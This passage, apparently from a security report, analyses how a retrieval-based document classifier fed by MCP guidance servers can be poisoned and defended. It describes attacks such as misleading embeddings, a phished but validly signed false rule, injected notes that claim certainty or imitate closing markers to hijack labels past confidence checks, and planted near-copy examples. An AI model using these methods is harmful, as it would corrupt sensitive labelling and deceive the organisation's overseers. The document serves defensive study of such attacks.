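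Choosing rules by folder works less well when a document's content determines which rules apply. For example, the system would apply the marketing rules to an earnings table saved in a marketing folder. The company can reduce this risk by putting a few of its most important rules in every prompt. Rule 12 is one sentence long, so including it adds little text.

Past examples are harder to check because the host doesn't know in advance which ones resemble the new document. It can request a fixed set by identifier, as with rules, but that set may leave out the most similar examples. To use similarity search, the host can either search the library itself or require proof that the server searched correctly.

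### Running the search inside the host

The host can download a signed snapshot of the whole library and search its own copy. The guidance server then only distributes files and has no control over which examples reach the prompt.

Comparing a new document with every stored embedding is practical for a library of moderate size. If each embedding has 1,024 four-byte numbers, 30,000 embeddings take up about 123 megabytes. The comparison takes about 31 million multiplications, which an ordinary processor can do in a fraction of a second. A million examples would need about 4.1 gigabytes, which many servers could also hold.

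The host should not trust embeddings that come with the snapshot, even if the signature covers them. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis point out that a signature shows who published an embedding but not whether it represents the text beside it. Someone who controls publishing could send harmless, approved text with embeddings chosen to move it up or down the search results, and a reviewer would not detect this by reading the text.

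The obvious check is to recompute each embedding and accept small differences, since the same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis worked out how much this tolerance gives away. Let θ₁ be the angle between a query and the correct document, and θ₂ the angle between the query and its closest competitor. If the check tolerates a deviation of α, an attacker can move the competitor's embedding up to α closer to the query. The competitor then comes first whenever

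θ₂ − θ₁ < α

These gaps are usually small. In a collection of 950 encyclopedia passages, the median gap was 5.2° with one embedding model and 7.4° with another. Even a tolerance of 2.6° left 25% of queries open to manipulation with the first model and 17% with the second. Devices with little computing power often calculate embeddings with low-precision numbers. A tolerance loose enough for one such method, 25.3°, left 98% to 100% of queries open. These figures assume that the attacker knows the exact query. An attacker who knew only other questions about the same passage could still manipulate 81% and 44% of queries, respectively, at the loosest setting.

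The researchers then tested the effect on answers. They added one approved note, which stated that the requested information was not available, and gave it a misleading embedding within the loose tolerance. The note was among the three retrieved passages for 94% of questions, and the share of correct answers fell from 75% to 39%. With the 2.6° tolerance, the note was retrieved for only 2% of questions, because it was off-topic and its embedding needed a larger change than that tolerance allowed. A past example that already resembles the new document would need a much smaller change.

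The host can avoid the problem by discarding the supplied embeddings and computing its own from the signed text. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis processed 57,638 short documents in 277 seconds on a laptop processor with a small embedding model. A larger model took 966 seconds for 5,000 documents. At those rates, 30,000 examples would take about two and a half minutes with the small model and just over an hour and a half with the larger one. After that, the host would only need to process new or changed records.

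Silently discarding the supplied embeddings would also hide any tampering. For databases that store embeddings in compressed form, the researchers propose that the host compare the supplied codes with its own before replacing them. The host accepts a different code only where its own result is so close to a boundary that rounding could explain the difference. This method accepted every honest embedding in their samples on three kinds of machine, and detected all 60 embeddings that they had altered in a compressed index, all of which had passed a tolerance check.

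The main drawback of searching in the host is the risk to confidentiality. The host would hold every past example, including the Confidential ones, instead of receiving only five at a time, so anyone who broke into it could copy the whole library.

### Demanding proof that the search was correct

A verifiable search lets the library stay on the server. Along with the results, the server sends evidence that it ran an agreed search method on a particular snapshot. In the simplest version, which extends the hash tree, the server sends every record the search examined and the hashes that link those records to the signed top hash. The host then repeats the search on those records.

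That version produces a lot of data. Zhou and colleagues measured 77.61 megabytes for one query on 999,000 embeddings of 3,072 numbers each, and the embeddings themselves made up 93.1% of it. Their system, VIDA, sends short cryptographic commitments instead of the embeddings, with one combined proof that the distances are right. It also places records that the search tends to visit together near each other in the hash tree, which shortens the proof.

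Other systems use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a result is correct without revealing the data behind it. In *V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the operator publishes a fingerprint of each snapshot and produces a proof only when someone challenges a result. The table compares the overhead. Its figure for *zkRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is one that Zhou and colleagues cite.

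| System | Size of library | Cost per query |
|---|---|---|
| ANNProof, an earlier system | 999,000 | 6.1 seconds in total, for 400 results |
| VIDA, fastest version | 999,000 | 0.5 seconds in total, for 400 results |
| V3DB | Up to 8,192 | 0.8 seconds and 11 GiB of memory to make the proof |
| V3DB | Up to 65,536 | 24 seconds and 447 GiB of memory to make the proof |
| zkRAG | 1 million | About 26 seconds to make the proof |

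Checking a V3DB proof takes about 11 milliseconds, so the server does nearly all the computing. The invented company's library would be no larger than the one in V3DB's larger test. At 24 seconds each, proofs for a day's 20,000 documents would take more than five and a half days of computing.

Random checks would be practical. If the host recorded each query and result and challenged 1% of them, the server would need about 80 minutes a day to make 200 proofs. A server that manipulated the results for all 200 earnings drafts in a day would have about an 87% chance of facing at least one challenge for which it couldn't produce a valid proof. This works only if the server can't predict which results the host will challenge and the host counts a refusal as a failure. The host would also discover the manipulation only after the drafts had received their labels.

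A valid proof leaves several gaps:

- The search may still miss the best example. These systems prove that the server followed an approximate method, which skips much of the library to save time. With V3DB's settings for cheap proofs, the true nearest item came first in 45% of searches on one standard dataset and was among the first 100 in 87%. An ordinary approximate search with the same settings did about equally well, so the proof was not the cause.
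- V3DB's proof starts from the query's embedding. If the server computes that embedding from the document, it can search correctly for the wrong thing, so the host should compute it.
- Qiu and colleagues leave it to the application to decide which snapshot is current, so the host still needs signed version numbers and expiry dates.
- Zhou and colleagues assume that the owner of the data is honest. A proof of correct search on a snapshot with misleading embeddings would still be valid.

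These proof systems are still at the research stage. V3DB, zkRAG, VIDA and a fourth from Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VERIF*, all appeared between March and November 2026. They make most sense when an outside provider holds a library that is too large or too private to hand over. A company that runs its own host and has tens of thousands of examples gets a stronger guarantee with less effort by searching inside the host.

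### What MCP guarantees about content

The Model Context Protocol carries guidance but doesn't show that anyone approved it. Encryption between host and server protects a message in transit, but a compromised server can change the message before encrypting it. *MCP-38*, a catalogue of 38 threats (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), notes that the protocol doesn't require cryptographic proof of a server's identity or of its content. A host trusts a server because of its web address or location on disk.

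The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, found the same gap. Its *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) lists missing integrity controls as one of twelve categories of threat and warns that unsigned responses can deliver poisoned results. Under its recommendations, organisations that develop servers "must" sign their code, but signing the resources that a server returns is only an option "when supported".

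The coalition also recommends running servers in protected hardware that can report which code it is running. At the invented company, this could reveal a modified guidance server, but not a false rule that the approved code had read from the store.

*Oracle Poisoning* (2026), a paper on corrupted knowledge graphs, notes that current MCP implementations supply no information about where data came from. It proposes giving each entry a signed hash that links it to the event or change that produced it, and telling the AI agent when an entry lacks one. A labelling host should reject such an entry rather than only flag it, because models rarely mention conflicts in their prompts.

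*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) maps existing MCP defences to the parts of the system where they operate. Most protect tools, and gaps persist in the host, the connection between host and server, and the software supply chain. A check on guidance belongs in the host.

All four documents are older than the July 2026 version of the protocol. But the schemas and modification dates that the current version allows don't fill the gap, because the server supplies both. A company can fill it without waiting for a new version. The server can put the snapshot number, the record's position in the hash tree and the neighbouring hashes in ordinary fields next to the text, and the host then checks them. The company has to write the checking code itself or find a product that includes it.

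### Why pinning a tool doesn't protect its data

Several projects address a related problem, silent changes to servers. Kraishan's census of all 21,643 servers in the official registry found such changes in 40.6% of those with more than one version. The servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious security weakness. Kraishan suggests that careless maintenance explains both, but the study can't show that either causes the other.

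Kraishan recommends that the registry keep versions of tool definitions and that users consent again when a server's address changes. Until these changes are in place, a client can "pin" a server by recording its address and the hashes of its software packages at first use and warning the user if they change.

The security company Trail of Bits describes mcp-context-protector in *We built the security layer MCP always needed*. It sits between the host and the server and blocks everything until a person has reviewed the server's instructions and the descriptions of its tools and their parameters. If a tool's description later changes, the protector blocks that tool, and if the server's instructions change, it blocks the whole server. Trail of Bits warns that people may start approving changes without reading them if a server changes often, and suggests that security engineers review changes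 centrally.

In a second project, the Extended Tool Definition Interface, developers sign their tool definitions so that a host can check where a definition came from as well as whether it has changed. This takes more work because developers of both servers and host applications have to manage keys.

Both methods protect a tool's description, but neither verifies the data the tool returns. For example, the guidance server's search tool might have the description "Returns five past documents similar to the query, with their labels." That description is accurate whether the tool returns last quarter's earnings draft labeled Confidential or Internal. The protector can optionally scan replies for injected instructions, but a false label doesn't contain any. A pinned description would also stay the same after a one-line change to the server's code like the one in postmark-mcp.

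Pinning is still useful for a guidance server because it would reveal a new tool or a rewritten parameter. Recording the server's address would also help expose an impostor, but the host needs signed records too.

### What a signature cannot show

A valid signature doesn't make a record correct. In an earlier study by Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, a poisoned pack with a valid signature passed every check they applied to packs.

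They later tried to screen the content of updates automatically, using a small language model trained to detect contradictions between statements. It failed to detect silent changes to facts, with an AUC of 0.18, where 0.5 is chance. When an update copied an existing passage and changed one fact, the model tended to classify the two as consistent because they shared so many words. A false Rule 12 that keeps the original sentence and adds "once the quarter has closed, they become Internal" is a change of this kind. A check for near copies with small edits reached 0.998 in an exploratory test, but an attacker could defeat it by rewording the whole passage.

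Suppose an editor in finance receives a convincing email that appears to come from the legal department and asks for that exception. The editor drafts it, a hurried approver accepts it, and the publishing program signs the new snapshot. The false rule now has a valid signature, the latest version number and a correct place in the hash tree, so the host retrieves it for every earnings draft. A known-answer test might reveal the mistake, but none of the checks on the guidance would. They would even protect the false rule, because the host would reject last week's snapshot, which has the true Rule 12, as out of date. The company would have to approve the old wording again and publish it under a new number.

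## Can false guidance be detected from the model's decisions?

Even an approved false rule can do harm only by changing labels. The company can look for wrong labels by testing the model on documents whose category it already knows, by watching the model's confidence and the mix of labels, or by getting an independent judgement.

### Known-answer tests

A known-answer test is a document whose correct category the company has already decided. The host runs the document through the whole system, with guidance from the server, and compares the new label with the correct one.

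Suppose a false rule affects a share p of all documents, and the company picks n test documents at random. Each test misses the affected group with probability 1 − p, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one test falls in the group is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For Rule 12, p is 1%. A set of 100 tests has a 63% chance of including an affected document, and a set of 300 has a 95% chance.

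The model may not always follow the false rule. If it mislabels a share f of the affected documents, p becomes pf in the formula. With f at one half, the chance that the rule causes at least one wrong label is 39% in 100 tests and 78% in 300.

Someone also has to notice that label among the ordinary errors. A model that is right 86% of the time would get about 42 of 300 random tests wrong on a normal day. The company should therefore keep only tests that the model usually passes, and repeat a failed test before raising an alarm, since labels can change from run to run.

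### Tests written for each rule

A random set of 300 tests contains about three earnings drafts and may contain none. If the company instead writes three tests for each of its 100 rules, the 300 tests always cover Rule 12.

The tests also have to cover the part of the rule that an edit might change. To catch the false exception for closed quarters, for example, the tests for Rule 12 need to include a draft from a closed quarter, as well as a draft from the current quarter and a set of published results. Someone other than the rule's editor should write the tests, because a dishonest editor could choose ones that the false rule passes.

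Research on testing software built on language models supports this grouping. *CASPER* (2026) cites an argument by Ma and colleagues that developers should track groups of related test items because an average over all items is too coarse. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual trial on several versions of Claude. Results on database and login tasks stayed stable between versions, but results on tasks with structured data changed more, a difference that an overall score could have hidden.

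*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes running a fixed set of tests whenever the model, the prompt template or the search ranking changes, and after major updates to the stored documents. A guidance service should run its tests after every edit, since one added clause is enough to make Rule 12 false. It should also run them on a regular schedule, because it won't be told about an attacker's edits. A shorter interval means fewer wrong labels before someone notices the change, as with the expiry of signed lists.

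A document for which two answers are almost tied is a more sensitive test than a clear-cut one, because even a tiny change in the model can tip the answer. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, used such prompts to look for small changes in commercial models. They sent random prompts three times each, with randomness at its lowest setting, and kept those that produced more than one answer. Finding enough of them took fewer than 1,500 requests for most services.

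Their method detects changes in models, not in guidance, but a small edit to the guidance should likewise show up early in the label of a document on the border between Internal and Confidential. Harmless rewording may also change that label. A new exception can change the labels of documents that used to be clear-cut, so the company needs to test with both borderline and clear-cut documents.

Random tests and tests for each rule are both unlikely to reveal an attack on a single document. If a planted example flips one of the day's 20,000 documents, the affected share p is 0.005%, and 300 random tests have a 1.5% chance of including that document. Tests for each rule don't help because the attack leaves the rules intact, and the planted example ranks high in retrieval only for its target. A check for duplicates among the retrieved examples, like Alparslan's, suits this case better.

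A compromised server could also learn to recognise test documents and return true guidance for them. The company should replace its tests regularly and submit them in the same way as ordinary documents.

### Confidence scores

Many classifiers return a probability with each label, so a company could send every low-confidence answer to a person. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, tested this safeguard in November. They used three language models, gpt-6-luna, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash, and two decision models, Jev and Microsoft-Decision-1. The systems sorted news articles into four topics and labelled film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers added text that named a wrong label and counted a "hijack" when the system returned that label.

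On news, hijacked answers usually had lower confidence than normal ones, and confidence separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.93. But a working safeguard needs a fixed cutoff, and the researchers set theirs to flag about 5% of normal answers. On the three language models, this cutoff missed 36% to 73% of the hijacks caused by a short note claiming that editors had verified the wrong topic.

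They then added one sentence to the note, calling the label certain and asking the model to give it full probability. With this addition, the cutoff missed 95% to 100% of hijacks, and hijacks became more common. In the first of two runs on news, the short note alone hijacked between 23% and 60% of articles, depending on the model, and the note with the added sentence hijacked at least 99%.

The cutoff fails because most normal answers have a probability close to 1. The researchers had to set it between 0.62 and 0.72 in that run to raise an alarm on only 5% of normal answers, so a wrong answer with a probability of 0.73 passed. When they allowed alarms on 10% of normal answers, the cutoff still missed 22% to 45% of the hijacks from the short note and at least 86% of those from the longer one. At the invented company, even the 5% setting would send 1,000 documents a day to reviewers.

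In one test, the researchers put each article between markers and told the models to distrust everything inside. The attack text imitated the closing marker so that a forged notice replacing the rules seemed to come from outside the article. It hijacked gpt-6-luna's answers on 37 of 95 articles, and 27 of those answers passed the confidence check. On Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash, it hijacked at most 3 of 95.

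The position of the genuine rules probably explains much of the difference. On gpt-6-luna, the rules came after the question, while the other two models received them in the system message, the part of a request meant for the developer's instructions. When the researchers moved the same rules to the system message on gpt-6-luna, the note that claimed certainty succeeded 3% of the time, down from 33%.

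All the false text in this study was inside the item and none came from a guidance server, so the percentages don't predict what a false rule would do. The cutoff is probably weak against false rules too, because its weakness depends on how confident the model is in the wrong answer, not on where the false text came from. A false Rule 12 doesn't need to include a claim of certainty, since the host has already told the model to apply it. In Bodner's example from a bank, Jev gave a wrong topic 82% probability after reading three false labels. That would have passed the cutoff of 0.66 that Yao and colleagues used for Jev in one of their news tests.

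The best defence in the study was to tell the model to distrust the document it is classifying. A host can't do the same with guidance, because the model needs it to classify. Low model confidence may still help decide which documents a reviewer reads first, most likely when a false rule conflicts with true examples in the same prompt.

### Monitoring the mix of categories

A false rule can also change how often each label appears. Suppose the invented company normally marks 20% of its documents Confidential, or 4,000 a day. If the false Rule 12 causes the model to mark 200 of them Internal instead, the Confidential share falls to 19%.

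If documents arrived like independent random draws, a drop of 200 in the daily count of Confidential documents would be easy to detect. The count would have a standard deviation of √(20,000 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 57, so the drop would be 3.5 standard deviations.

Real workloads vary much more, because a board meeting or a holiday changes what people write. If the daily share has a standard deviation of two percentage points, a one-point drop is well within the normal range. Averaging over n days reduces the standard deviation to 2/√n points if the days vary independently, so the drop would equal two standard deviations only after 16 days. By then, up to 3,200 earnings drafts would have been open to all staff.

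Earnings drafts also tend to bunch around the end of a quarter, so the Confidential share should rise then. A false rule that cancels the rise could leave the chart looking normal.

*Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) describes a method that updates a running score after each item instead of waiting for daily totals. The method multiplies the score by the item's likelihood under a changed mix divided by its likelihood under the normal one. In this example, each Confidential label would multiply the score by 0.19/0.20, or 0.95, and every other label would multiply it by 0.81/0.80, or 1.0125. The system raises an alarm when the score passes a limit. But these ratios assume a stable normal mix, so ordinary busy periods could trigger the alarm too.

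Small changes are hard to detect with confidence scores as well. *Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers* (2021) describes a classifier trained on handwritten digits without any 3s, then given images with a slowly growing share of 3s. A statistical test on its confidence missed the change when the share was small and detected it when the share was larger. Large faults can also go undetected. Chauvin and colleagues mention a fault at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at its peak and was not noticed for weeks.

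Monitoring each department separately makes the shift easier to see. Suppose the finance department produces 1,000 documents a day, and 300 are Confidential, including 200 earnings drafts. The false rule would cut finance's Confidential share from 30% to 10%. An attacker could hide even this drop with a second edit that makes the model label 200 harmless finance documents Confidential. A false rule about Project Heron might affect only ten documents a day and barely change any department's figures.

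### Human review of a sample

A person who knows the policy can label a sample of documents independently. By the formula for known-answer tests, a random sample of 200 documents a day has an 87% chance of including at least one earnings draft, and would include two on average. But at 86% accuracy, the model would also make about 28 ordinary errors in that sample, and a reviewer could easily assume that two mislabelled drafts were ordinary errors too.

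The company can learn more from the same effort by sampling 20 documents from each of ten departments. The finance sample would contain about four earnings drafts, with a 99% chance of at least one. If all four had the same wrong label, the reviewer would have good reason to read Rule 12. Re-running past decisions could then show how many other drafts were affected.

Reviewers should choose a label before they see the model's, so that its answer doesn't influence theirs. They also need a copy of the policy that doesn't come from the guidance server, or they may apply the same false rule. Random sampling is slow to detect false guidance that affects only a few documents. If the model classifies ten Project Heron documents a day, a random daily sample of 200 would include at least one of them only about one day in ten.

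### Why a second model adds little

Having a second model check the first costs much less than human review, but the two models may make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports how much independent information a panel of nine models provided. For k models whose errors have an average correlation of φ, a standard formula gives the number of effective votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

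The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern in multiple-choice questions. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model chose the right answer on 98.4% of them.

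Shared errors also weaken checks in which one model grades another. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judging models marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that if models consistently share an error, their answers contain no contradiction to detect.

Those errors arose without an attacker. When two models read the same false Rule 12, their errors have a more direct common cause. If their errors matched completely, φ would be 1 and the pair would be worth one vote. Yao and colleagues found nearly complete agreement when they showed hijacked articles to a second language model, which repeated the false label 99% to 100% of the time when the note claimed certainty. Asking the first model again in different words didn't help either.

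Jev was an exception and repeated only 10% to 12% of those labels. But that note rarely misled Jev in the first place, and Jev followed false examples in Bodner's tests, so it might also follow a false rule.

### A second source of guidance

A second classification is more useful if it relies on different guidance. The host could classify a sample of documents using the original policy, which the legal department keeps separately, and compare the labels with those based on the retrieved rules. Signatures already reveal unauthorised changes with less work, so this comparison is mainly useful for finding false rules that someone has approved.

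The company could also check its rules and past examples against each other. The host would classify a document once with only the rules and once with only the examples, and send it to a person if the labels differed. Under the false Rule 12, an earnings draft would probably be labeled Internal the first time and Confidential the second. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to change both the rules and the examples. Majumdar and colleagues found in their moderation tests that rules alone and examples alone worked about equally well overall, which suggests that this check is feasible. But they didn't report how often the two gave different labels to the same post, and frequent harmless disagreements would overwhelm the reviewers.

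### Answering from each example separately

The host can ask the model about the new document five times, with a different past example each time, and take a vote, instead of putting all five examples in one prompt. A false example can then affect only its own vote, so an attacker needs three false examples to be sure of winning.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach for question answering under the name RobustRAG. On multiple-choice questions, the closest of the paper's tasks to classification, it uses a plain majority vote. With ten retrieved passages, Llama 2 7B answered 78% of these questions correctly, compared with 79% without the defence. For 69% of the questions, the answer would provably stay correct whatever an attacker wrote in one of the passages. In a separate test on short-answer questions, the guarantee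 disappeared when half the passages were false. Voting took 1.63 times as long as generating a single answer.

Accuracy can fall much more when a question needs information from several passages. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared RobustRAG with its own method, which measures how each passage shifts a second model's internal state and removes the outliers. This table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B with ten passages, one of them false during attacks.

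| Questions | Measure | No defence | RobustRAG | RAGSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Accuracy without an attack | 78% | 67% | 71% |
| Natural Questions | Attack success | 38% | 6% | 3% |
| HotpotQA | Accuracy without an attack | 76% | 55% | 61% |
| HotpotQA | Attack success | 51% | 23% | 6% |
| MS MARCO | Accuracy without an attack | 86% | 79% | 72% |
| MS MARCO | Attack success | 32% | 6% | 5% |

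Without an attack, RAGSentinel lowered accuracy by up to 15 points across the three models tested, while RobustRAG's effect ranged from a gain of 5 points to a loss of 21. On Natural Questions, an answer took 0.49 seconds without a defence, 0.99 with RAGSentinel and 3.15 with RobustRAG.

The large loss on HotpotQA, where questions need several facts, suggests that separate answering may work poorly for rules. If one record contains Rule 12 and another contains a genuine exception to it, a model that sees them separately can't combine them. Separate answering therefore suits past examples better than rules.

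*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) loses less accuracy than RobustRAG by using the separate answers only to select passages. It finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other, and the model answers from that set. With GPT-4o-mini and no attack, it answered 76% of questions about recent news correctly, compared with 77% without a defence and 71% with RobustRAG. But its formal guarantee holds only if at most a fifth of the passages are false, and it settles ties in favour of higher-ranked passages. This tie-breaking rule suits web search, where top positions are hard to reach, but it would help an attacker in a library of past examples, where a planted near copy of the input ranks first.

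*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the embeddings of small groups of passages and keeps a group close to the majority. On MS MARCO, with 20% of the retrieved passages false, accuracy was 71% and attacks succeeded 1% of the time. The method requires more than half of the possible groups to be free of false passages. For example, five examples can form ten pairs, so one false example leaves six clean pairs, which is enough, but two leave only three. The method may also miss false labels, because replacing "Confidential" with "Internal" in a long document hardly changes its embedding.

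*RAGuard* (2026) describes a method that removes each passage in turn to see how the answer changes. It needed six model calls for five passages and reduced attack success from 3–10% to zero. Several planted copies with the same false label might defeat it, since removing one would leave the others.

When more examples vote, an attacker has to plant more copies, but not many more. In CaseLaw, the system that Lu and colleagues describe, eight near copies could be enough to win a vote among all 16 cases, because they would hold half the votes and win the tie-break on similarity.

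False rules can also outnumber true ones in a prompt while remaining rare in the store. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) reports tests that added false rules to 60 genuine rules for military missions. When 7.7% of the stored rules were false, or about five, the average prompt contained 2.65 of them, which would be just over half of a five-rule prompt. If an attacker overwrites Rule 12, voting can't recover the true version, because the host receives only one copy of the rule.

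## How do query logs and version control help find and undo the damage?

Suppose a reviewer at the invented company finds four earnings drafts wrongly marked Internal. To restore the true Rule 12, the company needs a saved copy, which version control provides. It also needs a log of which guidance each document received so that it can find the other mislabelled drafts.

### What version control has to cover

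Version control means keeping every past state of a set of files, along with who changed what and when. Programmers use it for code, and a company could keep Rule 12 in the same kind of system. But restoring the rule's text may not restore the old decisions, because the prompt also depends on other parts of the system. A snapshot should therefore fix the version of each of these:

- **Rules**, with their exceptions and dates.
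- **Past examples**, with their labels. The history should keep deleted examples too.
- **The search index and its settings**, such as how many rules the server returns.
- **The embedding model.** Embeddings from two models aren't comparable, so after a switch the server has to process the whole library again and may pick different examples for the same document.
- **The prompt template**, meaning the host's fixed instruction and the order in which it arranges the guidance.

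The company should also record the version of the classifying model. If a vendor runs that model and later withdraws it, however, nobody can repeat an old decision exactly.

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, recommend versioning prompts and retrieval indexes and linking each change to a person and a time. They describe an invented bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. When the complaint arrives months later, investigators need to know which model, prompt template and settings were in use, who approved them, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. In many organisations, that information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. Ojewale et al. therefore recommend recording approvals and exceptions, with the reasons for them, in the same place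 as the technical changes.

Investigators can check the reasons given for each change. If the entry for the false Rule 12 reads "requested by legal, by email", they can ask the legal department and learn that it sent no such email.

### From proposal to full use

An approver may find the closed-quarter exception to Rule 12 sensible when reading it, but would probably object after seeing a list of the documents it opens to all staff. The company can produce that list by running the new version in shadow mode, where the system processes real documents and records the answers without using them. The system retrieves Rule 12 for only about 200 documents a day, so a day in shadow mode takes about 200 extra model calls. If most of that day's drafts cover a closed quarter, most of the labels will change from Confidential to Internal.

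After shadow mode, the new version goes into a limited release, where it decides real labels for a small group. A random 5% of all documents would include only about ten earnings drafts a day, so one team in the finance department would be a better test group for this rule. It would show the effect sooner and still limit the harm.

The publishing program should never edit a snapshot in place, so that the company can return to an earlier version. Instead, it should write a new snapshot and then change the pointer that sets which one the servers use. If snapshots are signed, the company restores an old one by publishing its content under a new number. To speed this up, the company can let two people together restore any previously approved wording without a new review. One person shouldn't be able to do this alone, because an attacker could also do damage by restoring an outdated rule.

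### Meta's system for classifying its own data

In June 2026, Meta described a working system with most of these features. The system classifies the company's data to determine what its privacy controls should protect. A field called "age", for example, may hold a person's age or how long a computer keeps a temporary copy of something. Fixed rules, written as code, settle about 85% of requests within milliseconds. A language model handles the other 15%, which are new or ambiguous, using roughly 400 times as much computation.

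The system keeps human-reviewed labels separate from model-suggested ones. Reviewed labels are append-only, so a correction adds an entry and leaves the old one in place. A suggestion never becomes a reviewed label automatically. Meta's engineers saw why the separation matters when they scored one round of changes against the same model's earlier labels. The results seemed to improve, but a fixed set of human-reviewed labels showed that the system had drifted away from the policy.

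When the model's decisions follow a stable pattern, the system proposes a fixed rule to replace them. A simple pattern becomes a candidate if it covers at least two assets and at least 80% of the matching assets have the same label. A pattern that combines several conditions needs ten examples and 95% agreement. These low thresholds only select candidates, which must then pass a test on reviewed labels not used to create them, followed by a period in shadow mode. A person must approve any rule that could change how the company protects sensitive data. In shadow mode, one broad rule settled more requests automatically but missed more items in a sensitive category, so the engineers narrowed it before it affected any real decision.

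Publishing uses fixed versions and a pointer, as described above, and adds a check called compare-and-swap. The pointer moves only if it still points to the version the publisher expected, so two people publishing at once can't silently overwrite each other's work.

Each result includes the category, a confidence score, the supporting evidence, any rule that matched, and the versions of the context, rules and prompt. In one review, engineers used these records to work out why an asset had received its label, without running the language model again.

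In Meta's design, code applies a false rule to every matching item, whereas a language model might sometimes ignore it. But engineers can run the old and new versions of a rule over stored inputs and list every label that differs. Meta gives no error rates and doesn't describe recovering from a false rule that reached full use, so its account is better evidence that the process is practical than that it limits damage.

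### What to record for each decision

For each document, the host should write one log entry with enough detail for someone to reconstruct the decision later.

| Field | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|
| Document identifier and content hash | Find the document and the exact draft that the model read |
| Query | Repeat the search |
| Identifier, hash and position of each returned record | See which version of each rule and example was in the prompt |
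| Snapshot number | Restore the rest of the guidance as it was |
| Versions of the model, embedding model and prompt template, with settings | Run the same system again |
| Answer, with its probability if there is one | Compare it with a new answer |
| Time, and the identity of the server that replied | Find a single faulty or hostile server among several copies |

The snapshot number can't replace the hashes. A compromised server can report the right number and still send a false record.

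Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, give a similar list for AI agents, including the user's identity, the original prompt, each tool's name and parameters, the server's identity and the full response. They warn that when a whole organisation shares one access token, the log records every action under the same identity. At the invented company, a shared editing login would hide who had rewritten Rule 12.

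They also link their controls to standards that auditors already use. Under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for information security, these logs support the controls on logging, monitoring, incident planning and evidence collection. Under ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the management of AI systems, they support the controls on event logs and on recording where data came from. In the risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, they supply figures for the "Measure" function, such as how often user-written content contains an attempted injection. A company can use this mapping to fit guidance logs into an audit it already has to pass, but the mapping doesn't test whether the controls work.

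Logging adds little delay and takes up little storage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites measurements of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event for tamper-evident logs of agents' actions. At those rates, 20,000 entries a day would add about one second of total delay and take up 10 megabytes, or 3.7 gigabytes a year. The entries are small because they contain mostly identifiers and hashes, and the full texts are stored separately.

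### Why the host should keep its own log

The guidance server can't log the whole decision, because it never sees the label. A compromised server could also send a false Rule 12 and write the true one in its log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the general point that a tamper-evident log still requires trust in its operator if that operator also runs the system. The company should therefore have the host write the main log and keep the server's log as a second record. If the two logs have different hashes for Rule 12 on the same request, one of them is wrong. The NSA found that many MCP servers have minimal logs or none, so this setup would be an improvement.

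An intruder in the host's log could still delete the entries that show the false rule. A hash chain makes such edits visible. Each entry's hash covers the hash of the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the content of entry i, and H and ‖ have the same meanings as in a hash tree. If someone changes entry 500, its hash no longer matches, and correcting that hash breaks the link to entry 501. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a checking program that recomputes the chain from the beginning and reports the first break. The program distinguishes between a missing number, a wrong link to the previous entry and an altered entry.

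*KYA* (2026) traces the idea to work by Bellare and Yee in 1997 and by Schneier and Kelsey in 1998. KYA, a logging system for AI agents, adds a secret key to the hash calculation, so an intruder without the key can't compute valid hashes. It also marks the type of each value, because a careless encoding can turn two different entries into the same text, which would give them the same hash.

An intruder who can rewrite the whole log can defeat a plain chain by recomputing every hash from the first changed entry onwards, which makes the new chain look valid. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which concerns robots controlled by language models, recommends regularly signing the latest hash or sending it to a separate trusted service. A rewritten chain won't match the saved hash. The interval between saves determines how many recent entries an intruder could alter unnoticed. At the invented company, that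 would be up to about 830 entries with hourly saving and up to 20,000 with daily saving.

Chaining the log entries together cannot reveal that the host never wrote one. The company can look for missing entries by comparing the log with the document store, since every labelled document should have an entry. If an attacker controls the host, entries may already be false when they are written.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically but doesn't require cryptographic protection for the records.

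### Protecting logs that contain sensitive documents

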